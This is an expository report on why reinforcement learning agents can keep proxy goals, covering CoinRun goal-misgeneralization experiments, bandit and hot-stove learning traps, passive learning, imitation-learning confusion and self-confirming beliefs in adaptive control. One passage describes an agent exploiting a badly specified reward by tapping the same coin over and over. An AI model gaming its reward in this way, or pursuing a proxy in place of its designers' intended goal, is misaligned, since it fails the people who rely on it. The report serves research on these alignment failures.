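# How a reinforcement learning agent's own choice of experience can preserve a proxy goal

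## How a reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) return a new situation and a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The agent therefore learns from records of its own behaviour rather than from a teacher's examples of the right move. If it learns a slightly wrong lesson, its resulting behaviour affects whether it ever meets the situations that would expose the mistake.

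### The basic terms

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, build their account from a handful of terms. A state is whatever information the agent has about its environment at a given moment; in a video game it may be the pixels on the screen. An action is one of the choices open to the agent in that state, such as a jump. After each action the environment sends back the next state and a single number, the reward. The return is the total reward from some moment onward, and algorithms usually discount it so that later rewards count for less:

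$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a 10-point coin that the agent reaches on its hundredth step adds about 9.1 to the return from the first step.

The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and learning consists of changing the network's weights. The value functions $v_\pi(s)$ and $q_\pi(s,a)$ give the expected return from state $s$ and from taking action $a$ in state $s$, assuming the agent follows $\pi$ afterwards. The value of a state therefore depends on what the agent does next. For example, a corridor that ends in treasure has a low value under a policy that always turns back halfway.

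### One cycle of training

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used algorithm and a convenient one to follow through a full cycle. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It is a policy gradient method. These methods adjust the action probabilities directly and have their own difficulty with rarely tried actions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained game-playing agents with PPO in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and the settings they list give a sense of the scale.

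In each round, the current policy plays 256 copies of the game in parallel for 256 steps each, for a total of 65,536 steps. For every step, the program records the state, the action, the probability the policy gave that action, and the reward. One part of the network, the actor, chooses the actions, and another, the critic, estimates the value of each state. The optimizer then goes through the batch three times in small portions, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate and lowering it for those that turned out worse. A clipping rule limits how far the policy can move in one round, and a small bonus favours policies that keep some randomness. The program then deletes the batch, and the updated policy starts to gather the next one. A run of 200 million steps repeats this about 3,000 times.

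Researchers call experience of this kind on-policy data because the policy being updated is the one that gathered it. The match is exact only at the start of each update. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that each further pass over the batch trains a policy that has already drifted from the one that acted, and that PPO compensates by weighting each sample by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. The drift is small because the number of passes is small and the data is discarded after each cycle.

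If the policy gives an action a probability of one in a thousand in some state, the agent takes that action about once in every thousand visits to the state, so the optimizer gets little data about it. If the policy never leads to a state, the batch contains no data about that state. Because the program discards old batches, what the agent learned in the first hours of training survives only in the network's weights.

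### Data that does not depend on the learner

Supervised learning, the more common form of machine learning, instead uses a fixed set of examples, each supplied with its correct answer. Suppose a classifier learning to tell dogs from wolves in photographs mistakes huskies for wolves. On the next pass through the collection, it sees the same husky photographs with the same labels, because its errors don't affect which examples it gets. A label also gives the right answer, whereas a reward only grades the action the agent took.

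A reinforcement learning agent has to both explore, by taking actions other than the ones it currently rates highest to learn from the outcome, and exploit, by taking the highest-rated action to collect the reward it expects. Each comes at the other's expense. An agent that always picks the action it rates highest gets no returns for the alternatives and may never learn that one of them is better. Sutton and Barto point out that this conflict does not arise in the purest forms of supervised learning.

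Off-policy learning falls between these two cases. It uses experience gathered by another policy, such as an older version of the agent, a conventional controller or a human expert. The learner can then improve one policy while acting with a more exploratory one. This requires what Sutton and Barto call coverage, which means that the policy that gathered the data must at least occasionally take every action that the policy under study might take in the same situation. A log of careful human driving, for example, has no information about what happens after a swerve that no driver in the log ever made. Even PPO can in principle reuse older batches, an option that *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) examines.

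### CoinRun and the wrong goal

The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to pursue, and the assumption throughout is that the reward measures it correctly. A proxy goal is a different goal that leads to similar behaviour in most training situations. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of trained systems ending up with proxy goals. The concern is older than these experiments, and Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of related ideas to 2016. Much of that discussion was by analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and produced creatures that care about food and love.

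The best known of these experiments uses CoinRun, a side-scrolling game from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. On the training levels, "move right" and "get the coin" had required the same behaviour, and the agents had learned to move right.

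The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, a term they took from a group at DeepMind after first using "objective robustness failure". In an ordinary failure, an agent in unfamiliar surroundings gets stuck or flails about, but here it keeps its skills and uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The researchers define the distinction by comparing two explanations of an agent's path through the environment. In one, the agent pursues some reward function, and in the other, it follows a mechanical rule that maps observations to actions. If the goal-seeking explanation fits better and the reward is low, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. They checked the definition on hand-constructed paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The calculated probability that a path was goal-directed was 0.9999 for one that led straight to the goal's former position and about 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it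 struck a memorized route. The researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that they never formally define what counts as low reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser definition that applies to any learning system. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour there must fit some other goal. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything. This report likewise uses "goal" to describe what the behaviour achieves.

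Further tests showed that the CoinRun agent had learned something odder than "move right" alone. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The critic rated the end of the level far above everything else, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going, although the critic gave its highest rating to the spot just before the wall. The actor and critic had trained on the same experience but learned different proxies. This matters for what training can repair, because PPO judges each action against the critic's estimate, which was itself tied to the wrong feature.

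Two other games produced different kinds of proxy. In one, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in training had favoured colour over shape. In the other game, agents earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key, and the training mazes held twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display. Collecting keys had been a good approximation to the real task while keys were scarce, and it offered more frequent successes.

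### What a few revealing levels changed

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some share of the training levels. A share of just 2% greatly reduced the agents' tendency to run past the coin, and larger shares reduced it further. They also worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would bump into it by accident. Even agents trained with no randomly placed coins got the coin somewhat more often than that, so it must have attracted them slightly.

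The 2% result is encouraging, and it probably worked because the level generator produced the unusual levels regardless of what the agent had learned. In these levels, dashing right earned nothing unless the route happened to cross the coin, so the accidental collisions stood out as the runs that earned reward. These runs are contradicting experience, meaning sampled outcomes that push the learner away from the proxy goal, and the agent could not avoid the levels where they could occur.

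In one set of maze experiments, an agent (a mouse) learned to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner. In test mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it still went to the corner. The researchers then varied the cheese's position in training within a region around that corner, of size 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents did better on fully random mazes, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese. The researchers found this somewhat surprising.

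One plausible explanation is that the imperfection reduced the agent's return very little. With a discount factor of 0.999, an agent that heads for the corner and finds the cheese ten steps away loses about 1% of its return. The experiments also differed in that a few CoinRun levels put the coin anywhere, whereas every maze kept the cheese within the region, so going to that region and looking around remained an excellent strategy. How much reward the proxy loses, and how often, seems to matter more than whether it is strictly perfect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) later turned this idea into a formal classification of levels, which bears on how designers should choose them.

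### Withheld by the designers, or avoided by the agent

A distinguishing situation is one in which pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal. The standard CoinRun experiment had none, because the designers deliberately left them out. No policy could have found a coin in the middle of a training level, since the generator never put one there. The experiment shows what happens when the environment leaves the goal ambiguous, and the same could happen to a supervised learner with an incomplete set of examples. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, fits this reading. Its standard agent trained only on levels with the coin at the right. *CoinRun* reports that a second agent, built on a different algorithm, kept learning in the test levels without any reward information and generalized to the correct goal.

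An agent's behaviour can affect which situations it encounters. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent earns reward by chopping trees, and trees grow back faster the more of them remain. The agent learns continuously and nobody resets the world. At first it chopped clumsily and trees were plentiful, so all its experience was consistent with the proxy "chop as fast as possible". Once it became good at chopping, it stripped most copies of the world bare, which created the scarcity that distinguishes this proxy from the intended goal. After a long period of almost no reward, it learned to leave scarce trees standing. This recovery depended on the trees growing back. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent wiped them out permanently.

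As an agent becomes more competent, it can also stop visiting parts of its training environment. A version of CoinRun could have a side door near the start of every level, leading to a room where the coin lies in the middle of the floor and the right-hand end is empty. The main path would still end in a coin at the right. An untrained agent, moving more or less at random, might occasionally go through the door. But the main path reliably gives reward, so the policy soon runs right almost every time, and the program has already deleted the few batches in which the room appeared. If someone later starts the agent inside the room, it may well run past the coin, even though the room was part of the training environment and its reward was correct.

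Training may include situations that distinguish a proxy goal from the intended goal, but the agent's own behaviour may keep it away from them. Ordinary training might still bring in enough contradicting experience to correct the proxy, or the policy might keep producing data that agrees with it.

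## Which mistakes the agent's own experience corrects and which it leaves alone

An agent's own experience can push it away from a proxy goal in two ways. The agent can follow the proxy and earn less reward than it predicted, or do something else and earn more than it predicted. In a CoinRun level with a misplaced coin, for example, the agent might run to the end wall and find no coin, or it might hit the coin by accident. The agent gets the disappointing outcome by doing what it already does, but the better outcome enters the training batch only if the agent leaves its usual path.

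Disappointing outcomes also stop being useful sooner. The critic estimates what the current policy will earn, so after enough runs have ended at a bare wall, it predicts a low return in such levels and the next failure is no longer worse than predicted. If every run in those levels earned zero, the returns would give the optimizer no basis for favouring one action over another there. A disappointing outcome is enough on its own to change the agent's choice only when the agent already has a reasonable estimate of some alternative's value, and the disappointment lowers its estimate for the option it prefers below that.

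### Why the contradiction may be missing

Contradicting experience may be missing because the environment never offers it or because the policy never reaches it. The two can be told apart by asking whether another player, such as a random policy, a skilled human or a purpose-written script, could produce the contradicting outcome in the same environment. If none could, the environment lacks it, and if one could, the agent's own behaviour is keeping it out of the batch. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization can arise when an agent does not meet the situations that separate its goal from the intended one until test time, which could happen for either reason. The remedies differ because exploration cannot find situations that the environment lacks.

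"Never reaches" is a matter of degree, because a neural network seldom gives an action a probability of exactly zero. But an agent that goes through a side door on average once in a billion levels will almost certainly not do so in a run of a million levels.

Four examples show where these definitions are useful. One agent runs past a coin in mid-level, and whether its experience corrects this mistake depends on the training levels. The standard levels never contradict its proxy goal, while a few randomized levels provide both forms of contradiction. A misplaced coin behind a side door would also contradict the goal, but the agent's own habits keep it from reaching that coin.

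Collecting surplus keys is a subtler mistake for experience to correct. In the keys-and-chests training mazes, keys were scarce and none was ever surplus, so training gave no evidence against the habit. Suppose instead that a training maze holds two keys and one chest, and the agent spends 20 extra steps fetching the second key before it opens the chest. With a discount factor of 0.999, the detour reduces the return by about 2%. The critic has learned to predict the return with the detour included, so a typical run does not fall short of its prediction. Runs that happen to skip the second key do slightly better, and they are probably common because they depart only slightly from the usual route. The agent therefore often gets evidence against the detour, but each instance is weak. If returns vary between runs by about 30% of their average for unrelated reasons, it takes roughly 1,800 runs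 with the detour and 1,800 without it before a 2% difference amounts to two standard errors. A good critic removes some of that noise, but a proxy that reduces the return this little can still survive for a long time.

An agent may avoid a region because of early bad luck. Suppose it fell into a pit on its first few trips to the left half of a map, where the richest reward also lies, and now always goes right. A few more trips left would lead it to the reward. But going right yields about as much reward as the critic predicts, so the agent's usual behaviour produces little prediction error, however long training lasts. Only a better outcome on the left could correct the mistake.

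An agent's experience cannot correct a mistake in the reward function itself. Suppose the designers want the agent to carry coins to an exit, but the program gives 10 points for each touch of a coin, and the agent learns to tap the same coin over and over. Nothing the agent experiences will contradict that behaviour, because the reward function does reward tapping. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure from goal misgeneralization by the agent's score. An agent with a badly specified reward scores well on its reward function while behaving in an unintended way, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward function that trained it. Wider training levels and more exploration won't correct the coin-tapping, and exploration may even help the agent discover it sooner.

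### The arithmetic of an abandoned option

The shunned region has a counterpart simple enough to solve exactly. A multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is a reinforcement learning problem in which the situation never changes. The agent repeatedly chooses among a few options, or arms, and each pays a random reward. Suppose option A pays 0.5 per try and the learner knows this. Option B pays 1 with an unknown probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The learner starts with a uniform prior, which means that it treats every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, its estimate of $p$ is

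$$\hat{p} = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

The learner is greedy, so it tries B as long as this estimate is at least 0.5, that is, as long as B has succeeded at least as often as it has failed. Once failures outnumber successes, the learner switches to A and never returns, because the rewards from A contain no information about B.

Let $h$ be the probability that the learner ever leaves. On the first try, B fails with probability $1-p$ and the learner leaves at once. With probability $p$, B succeeds and successes lead by one. To leave from there, the learner has to lose that lead and then fall one behind, and each of these two drops has probability $h$. This gives

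$$h = (1-p) + p\,h^2,$$

which has the solutions $h = 1$ and $h = (1-p)/p$. The smaller solution is the correct one, so a learner always leaves an option whose true rate is 0.5 or less, and it leaves a better option with probability $(1-p)/p$. With a true rate of 0.8, that is 0.2/0.8, or 25%.

| True rate of B | Chance that the learner leaves B for ever | Average reward lost on each later try |
|---|---|---|
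| 0.30 | 100% | none, since leaving is right |
| 0.55 | 82% | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 67% | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 25% | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.45 |

A learner that overrates B always discovers its mistake. If B's true success rate is 0.3, the learner gives up on B after 2.5 tries on average, or after about 50 if it starts with the equivalent of 20 imaginary successes for B. Some exploration methods use this self-correction by starting from deliberately optimistic estimates. A learner that underrates B stops trying it, and so stops collecting the evidence that would change its estimate.

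Nearly all the risk of leaving comes early. With a true success rate of 0.8, four-fifths of the learners that ever leave do so on the first try. Once successes outnumber failures by ten, the chance of ever leaving is below one in a million. An early accident can therefore matter more than a great deal of later experience, which is a problem in reinforcement learning because the agent is least competent early on.

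None of these learners miscalculates. A learner that leaves after one failure estimates B's rate at one-third, which is correct given the prior and that failure. Averaged over the uniform prior, the abandoned options have a true rate of about 0.36, and most are worse than A. But about 69% of learners end up leaving B, although B is worse than A in only half of all cases. About 28% of those that leave have given up the better option, and nothing in their later experience distinguishes them from the rest.

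An agent with a proxy goal often overrates one course of action and underrates another. It keeps testing the course it favours. If that course yields more reward than the agent's low estimate for the alternative, the agent keeps the proxy goal, even when the alternative is much better.

### Whether a better learner escapes

The same failure can happen with other numbers. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) recounts the classic example, in which a greedy learner samples each of two arms once, the better arm returns 0, the worse one returns 1, and the learner stays with the worse arm forever. Similar failures occur with substantial probability even when the learner starts with many samples of each arm, and also when it is modestly optimistic or pessimistic. An exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows why a longer trial period helps less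 than it might seem. The probability that a good arm returns zero every time shrinks exponentially as the trial lengthens, but the learner also abandons a good arm whose average after the trial is below the lowest value the other arm's average ever reaches. The exercise derives a much larger lower bound on the chance of failure, proportional to the gap between the arms.

*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that the greedy rule can miss the best arm but is a respectable baseline when there are many arms and relatively little time. A plausible reason is that a learner with a hundred arms can discard a few good ones by accident and still do well, because it needs to keep only one. This suggests that wrongly abandoning an option does the most harm when the intended behaviour has no close substitutes.

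A greedy learner ignores the value of information, but even a learner that takes it into account may never correct a mistaken belief. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild studied a seller who does not know how customers respond to prices and chooses from a finite set of prices, each of which is an arm. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), he showed that a seller who follows the best possible policy is not, in general, certain to learn the truth eventually. Andrew McLennan reached a similar conclusion in 1984 for a seller who can set any price in a continuous range.

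The reason is discounting. Another experiment lowers expected reward now and may raise it later, and after enough bad results the expected gain no longer makes up for the loss. Suppose a patient learner in the bandit above gives up on B only after five straight failures at the start. B's true success rate is 0.8, so this happens to about one learner in 3,000 instead of one in four. Weighing the value of information therefore makes the mistake much rarer, but even a learner that maximizes its expected discounted reward can hold a false estimate forever.

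Real reinforcement learning agents seldom abandon an action completely, because their policies keep some randomness, but the asymmetry can persist anyway. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named it the hot stove effect and proposed it as an explanation of why people and organizations look averse to risk and resistant to change. Early models assumed complete avoidance, but Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that sampling less is enough. In his example, a learner takes two samples from an option whose true average payoff is zero, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. When the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the average of all its samples has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative in 58.7% of cases.

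The cause is that bad luck gets less dilution than good luck. If the first two samples average +1, ten more samples pull the expected overall average down to 1/6. If they average −1, one more sample brings it up only to −2/3. Denrell proved that the bias holds for any payoff distribution as long as better early results lead to more sampling. A version of the proof covers learners that give extra weight to the latest payoff, using the update

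$$z_{t+1} = (1-b)\,z_t + b\,x_t,$$

where $z$ is the current estimate, $x$ the new payoff and $b$ a fixed weight. Many reinforcement learning algorithms adjust their value estimates in much the same way.

For learners that average all their samples, the bias disappears in the long run if sampling continues. This strongly favours ordinary training, since an agent that keeps trying a neglected action, even at a low rate, will eventually accumulate evidence about it. An agent that gives more weight to recent payoffs or deletes old batches is less protected, because its estimates depend mostly on recent samples, and a few unlucky ones can lower its estimate of an action again at any time. Even a perfectly rational Bayesian learner is not entirely free of the bias. Denrell showed that such learners are right on average, but that when their payoffs and priors follow normal distributions, most of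 them end up with estimates below the prior mean. The bandit produced the same pattern, with beliefs correct on average and 69% of learners below 0.5.

### Learning traps in people

In the experiments on people, the false lesson is usually an overly broad rule, which resembles a proxy goal more than a false belief about one unlucky slot machine does. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, had 101 people play beekeepers. The cartoon bees came in 16 varieties, defined by four features with two possible values each, such as a striped or spotted body. Bees with one combination of two features were dangerous, and the other three-quarters were friendly. Harvesting honey from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, a sting cost 10 cents, and avoiding a hive cost nothing. One group learned whether a bee was dangerous only if they tried to harvest. The other group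 found out after every choice, including when they stayed away.

After 64 trials, both groups took a test without feedback. The group that had seen every outcome chose correctly in 81.5% of trials, against 71.5% for the group that had to approach a hive to learn about it. The second group's choices also more closely fitted a one-feature rule such as "avoid all striped bees". A player who follows that rule never gets stung, because all the dangerous bees are striped. But half of the striped bees are friendly, so the player misses a third of the available honey, with no disappointing outcome to reveal the mistake. A player who wrongly treated some dangerous bees as safe would soon be stung and could correct the mistake.

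Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with a computer model of category learning to find out what the trap requires. When the model received feedback only on the items it approached, it developed a lasting bias towards avoiding some good ones. It developed no bias when it received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen items, so the bias came from which outcomes it saw, not how many. The bias also disappeared when the researchers prevented the model from learning to focus on a few features. With full feedback, however, this focus helped the model learn. A preference for simple rules thus seems useful in itself but harmful when the learner's choices determine its evidence. The same may be true of neural networks that favour simple features.

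The human evidence has limits. The two groups differed in accuracy but not significantly in average points, partly because a few people with full feedback approached nearly every hive and lost points by doing so. The people who had to approach a hive to get feedback also explored more at the start than the others, which suggests that they recognized some of the value of information. Rich and Gureckis add that the original hot stove effect, with a single uncertain option, has been surprisingly difficult to produce in the laboratory, although Denrell describes the experimental support as good. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) later reported a series of experiments in which people reliably fell into the attention-based trap, even after interventions that the theory predicted would help.

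In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task with such a trap, and learned the task's true structure better. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, notes that friends and bosses can also supply the missing experience by drawing people into activities they would otherwise have avoided. The randomized CoinRun levels similarly gave the agent experience it had been missing.

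### What an agent's own data does correct

Self-generated data has one important advantage over any other kind, despite the problems described so far. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) demonstrated this by pairing two agents with the same architecture. The active agent played Atari games and learned from its own play. The passive agent trained on the same batches in the same order but played only when the researchers measured its score. The design follows a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which two kittens saw the same scenes, but only the one that controlled their movements developed adequate vision.

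Both Atari agents used Double DQN, an algorithm that estimates the return from each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn from data that was sufficient for the active agent. The two networks tended to give similar estimates for the actions that the active agent usually took and different estimates for the others. After 100 million steps, their highest estimates were for different actions in more than 75% of states, averaged over the games. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated the returns from some actions, and the overestimates grew during training.

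When the active agent overrates an action, it takes the action, earns less than expected and lowers its estimate. The passive agent learns only from the active agent's play. If it overrates an action that the active agent rates poorly, the next batch may contain no trial of that action to correct the estimate. Ostrovski and colleagues credit earlier work with the observation that an agent corrects overestimates by acting on its estimates, but needs exploration to correct underestimates.

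Another of their experiments tested whether data that resembles an agent's own can replace data it generates itself. The researchers trained an agent and then split it into two identical copies. One stopped learning but kept playing, and the other trained on the frozen copy's games. At first, this data came from the same policy that the learning copy had. The learning copy started near its best performance, but its score collapsed in all but the easiest games. As its estimates drifted, it came to favour actions that the frozen copy rarely tried, and no outcome corrected those estimates. An agent therefore needs data that keeps up with its current mistakes, which an earlier version of itself cannot provide.

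The passive agent improved substantially when 10% to 20% of its training data came from its own play, and at 50% the gap with the active agent disappeared. More updates on the same data made its performance worse. To test whether the passive agent was simply amplifying its own bad estimates, the researchers gave it the learning targets that the active agent computed, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. They concluded that the network was extrapolating wrongly to actions that the data covered poorly.

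The result is strong evidence for half of the asymmetry. But the experiment used the active agent's score as its benchmark, so it would not reveal a better strategy that both agents neglected. It also measured how well the agents played rather than what goals they pursued.

Imitation learning is a further case because the learner trains on someone else's behaviour throughout. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified what it calls causal misidentification, in which the imitator relies on features that accompany the expert's actions without causing them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common variety in which the misleading feature is the expert's previous action. A driver who has stopped at a red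 light will still be braking a tenth of a second later, so "repeat the last action" predicts nearly every moment of a recorded drive. But a car that follows this rule stays put when the light turns green. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes such imitators as having low error on the recordings but performing poorly once they are in control.

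Behavioural cloning cannot learn from the stationary car, because the recordings stay the same whatever the imitator does. A reinforcement learning agent rewarded for making progress would get evidence against its false rule by following it at its first traffic light. The remedy in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* also uses such evidence. It trains policies for many hypotheses about which features matter, then lets policies act in the environment to find out which hypothesis is right. The paper acknowledges that it validated this remedy in fairly simple synthetic settings.

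Some later methods need less interaction. The copycat method trains the imitator without access to the environment. Pfrommer and colleagues instead vary the starting conditions, and they tested their approach on two simple simulated control tasks. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human experts looked. An imitator's own practice is one way to break a false correlation, but outside knowledge about which features matter can sometimes replace that practice.

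An agent's own experience doesn't correct a mistake in its reward. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study that learned reward functions from people's comparisons of robot behaviour. In all three of its tasks, the learned reward relied on the wrong features, even with many comparisons. When an agent trains on such a reward, experience corrects only behaviour that the faulty reward scores poorly.

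## False beliefs that an agent's own behaviour can never refute

The greedy learner in the bandit example could permanently abandon a good option. An agent that builds a full model of its surroundings and weighs every observation correctly can make the same mistake if it holds a self-confirming belief, which is a false belief that leads to behaviour whose outcomes never contradict it. Such an agent can train indefinitely without discovering that the belief is false.

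### When the evidence stands still

Let $p(s' \mid s,a)$ be the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, with the reward counted as part of $s'$. Let $\theta$ be a false hypothesis about these probabilities. The likelihood ratio measures how well $\theta$ has predicted the agent's first $t$ steps, compared with the truth:

$$L_t = \prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \frac{\theta(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k)}{p(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k)}.$$

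Suppose the agent follows $\pi_\theta$, the policy that would be best if $\theta$ were true. The belief in $\theta$ is self-confirming if

$$\theta(s' \mid s, \pi_\theta(s)) = p(s' \mid s, \pi_\theta(s))$$

for every $s'$ and every state $s$ that the agent reaches. Each factor in the product is then 1, so the ratio never moves.

For example, suppose a level has a main path and a side door. The main path pays 1 with probability 0.6, and the agent knows this. The door pays 1 with probability 0.9, but under the false hypothesis it does so with probability 0.2. An agent that gives the false hypothesis a probability of 70% values the door at 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. If it considers only the next run, it takes the main path. Each outcome there is equally likely under both hypotheses, so after a million runs the agent still gives the false hypothesis 70%. One successful trip through the door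 would cut that to 34% and raise the door's estimated value to 0.66, so the agent would then choose the door.

As in the bandit, the opposite mistake doesn't last. If the door gave a reward with probability 0.2 and the agent believed the probability was 0.9, each unrewarded trip would divide the odds of the false hypothesis against the true one by eight.

A false belief can be permanent only if it predicts the results of everything the agent actually does exactly. If the false hypothesis also put the main path's success rate at 0.61 instead of 0.60, ordinary runs would slowly provide evidence against it, and the agent would try the door after about 5,500 runs on average.

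### Models that match only the closed loop

Control engineers met this problem in adaptive control, where a controller has to learn how a system responds while operating it. An obvious method, called certainty equivalence, is to find the model that makes the observations so far most probable at each step, then act as if that model were true. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, recount that Mandl proved in 1974 that this method finds the true model if any two candidate models make different predictions for every action in every state. Even a two-armed bandit violates this condition, and so does the side door example, because both hypotheses make the same predictions about the main path.

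Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, studied the general case of a finite set of candidate models, each with its own control rule fixed in advance. If the set includes the true model, the estimate settles on some model $\theta^*$ that correctly predicts what happens under that model's rule. Engineers call this closed-loop identification. The controller learns how the system behaves under its own control, but its predictions for other actions may be wrong.

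For example, let $x$ be the difference between a heated room's temperature and its target, and let $u$ be the heater's setting. At the next time step, the difference is $ax + bu$ plus noise. If the controller always sets $u = Kx$, this becomes $(a + bK)x$ plus noise, so the data determine only the sum $a + bK$. With $K = -2$, a room with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ produces the same data as a room with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. The survey *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) shows that no rule of the form $u = Kx$ can identify the true parameters, and gives this as the reason adaptive controllers add random signals to their inputs.

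Some of these errors are harmless. If heating is free, $K = -2$ is the best choice in both rooms because it cancels the whole difference. Once heating has a cost, the best $K$ depends on $a$ and $b$ separately, and confusing the two rooms can produce a worse controller. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) calls changes to a model that leave the data under the current controller unchanged "invisible directions", and defines a condition under which all of them are harmless.

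Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, found a way out of the trap. They noticed that the errors that survive closed-loop identification all lean the same way. Let $J(\theta,\pi)$ be the long-run average reward that policy $\pi$ would earn if $\theta$ were true, and let $J^*(\theta)$ be the best average that any policy could earn. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the settled estimate $\theta^*$, then

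$$J^*(\theta^*) = J(\theta^*, \pi^*) = J(p, \pi^*) \le J^*(p).$$

The first equality holds because $\pi^*$ is optimal for $\theta^*$, and the second because $\theta^*$ predicts correctly under $\pi^*$. The inequality holds because no policy can do better than the true optimum. The settled estimate can therefore understate the best achievable reward but never overstate it. In the door example, the best average is 0.6 under the false hypothesis but 0.9 in reality.

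Kumar and Becker's remedy was to bias the estimate towards optimistic models. Their controller picks the model that maximizes the likelihood multiplied by $f(J^*(\theta))^{\alpha(t)}$, where $f$ is an increasing function and the exponent $\alpha(t)$ grows without limit but more slowly than $t$. The bias therefore eventually outweighs any fixed preference for a pessimistic model that fits the data equally well, but it grows too slowly to stop the controller from rejecting a model that the data keep contradicting.

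If $f(x) = x$, $\alpha(t) = \ln t$, and the agent's initial 70% counts as a starting weight, the true hypothesis overtakes the false one on the ninth run, and the agent tries the door. If the door were the worse option, an agent following the same rule would go through it only about four times in a million runs.

Kumar and Becker proved that such controllers achieve the same long-run average reward as a controller that knows the true probabilities. Mete and colleagues later showed that the total reward lost grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Their proof assumes that the agent knows which transitions are impossible, and that under any fixed policy it gets from any state to any other in finite expected time. The second assumption means that the agent visits every place, so the guarantee covers neglected actions in familiar places but not rooms that an agent never enters.

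### Beliefs about what others would do

Game theorists found the same condition in beliefs about other players. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others. Those beliefs must be correct about the situations that arise in play, but they can be wrong about what the others would do in situations that never arise. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player's strategy is a best response to what the others would really do.

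*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an example from a simplified model of tax policy. A government chooses high or low redistribution, and then a citizen decides whether to invest. Under high redistribution the citizen doesn't invest, and the government's payoff is 1.5. Under low redistribution the citizen would invest, and the payoff would be 2. But the government believes the citizen wouldn't invest in either case, so it expects a payoff of only 1 from low redistribution. It therefore keeps redistribution high and never observes that the citizen would invest if redistribution were low.

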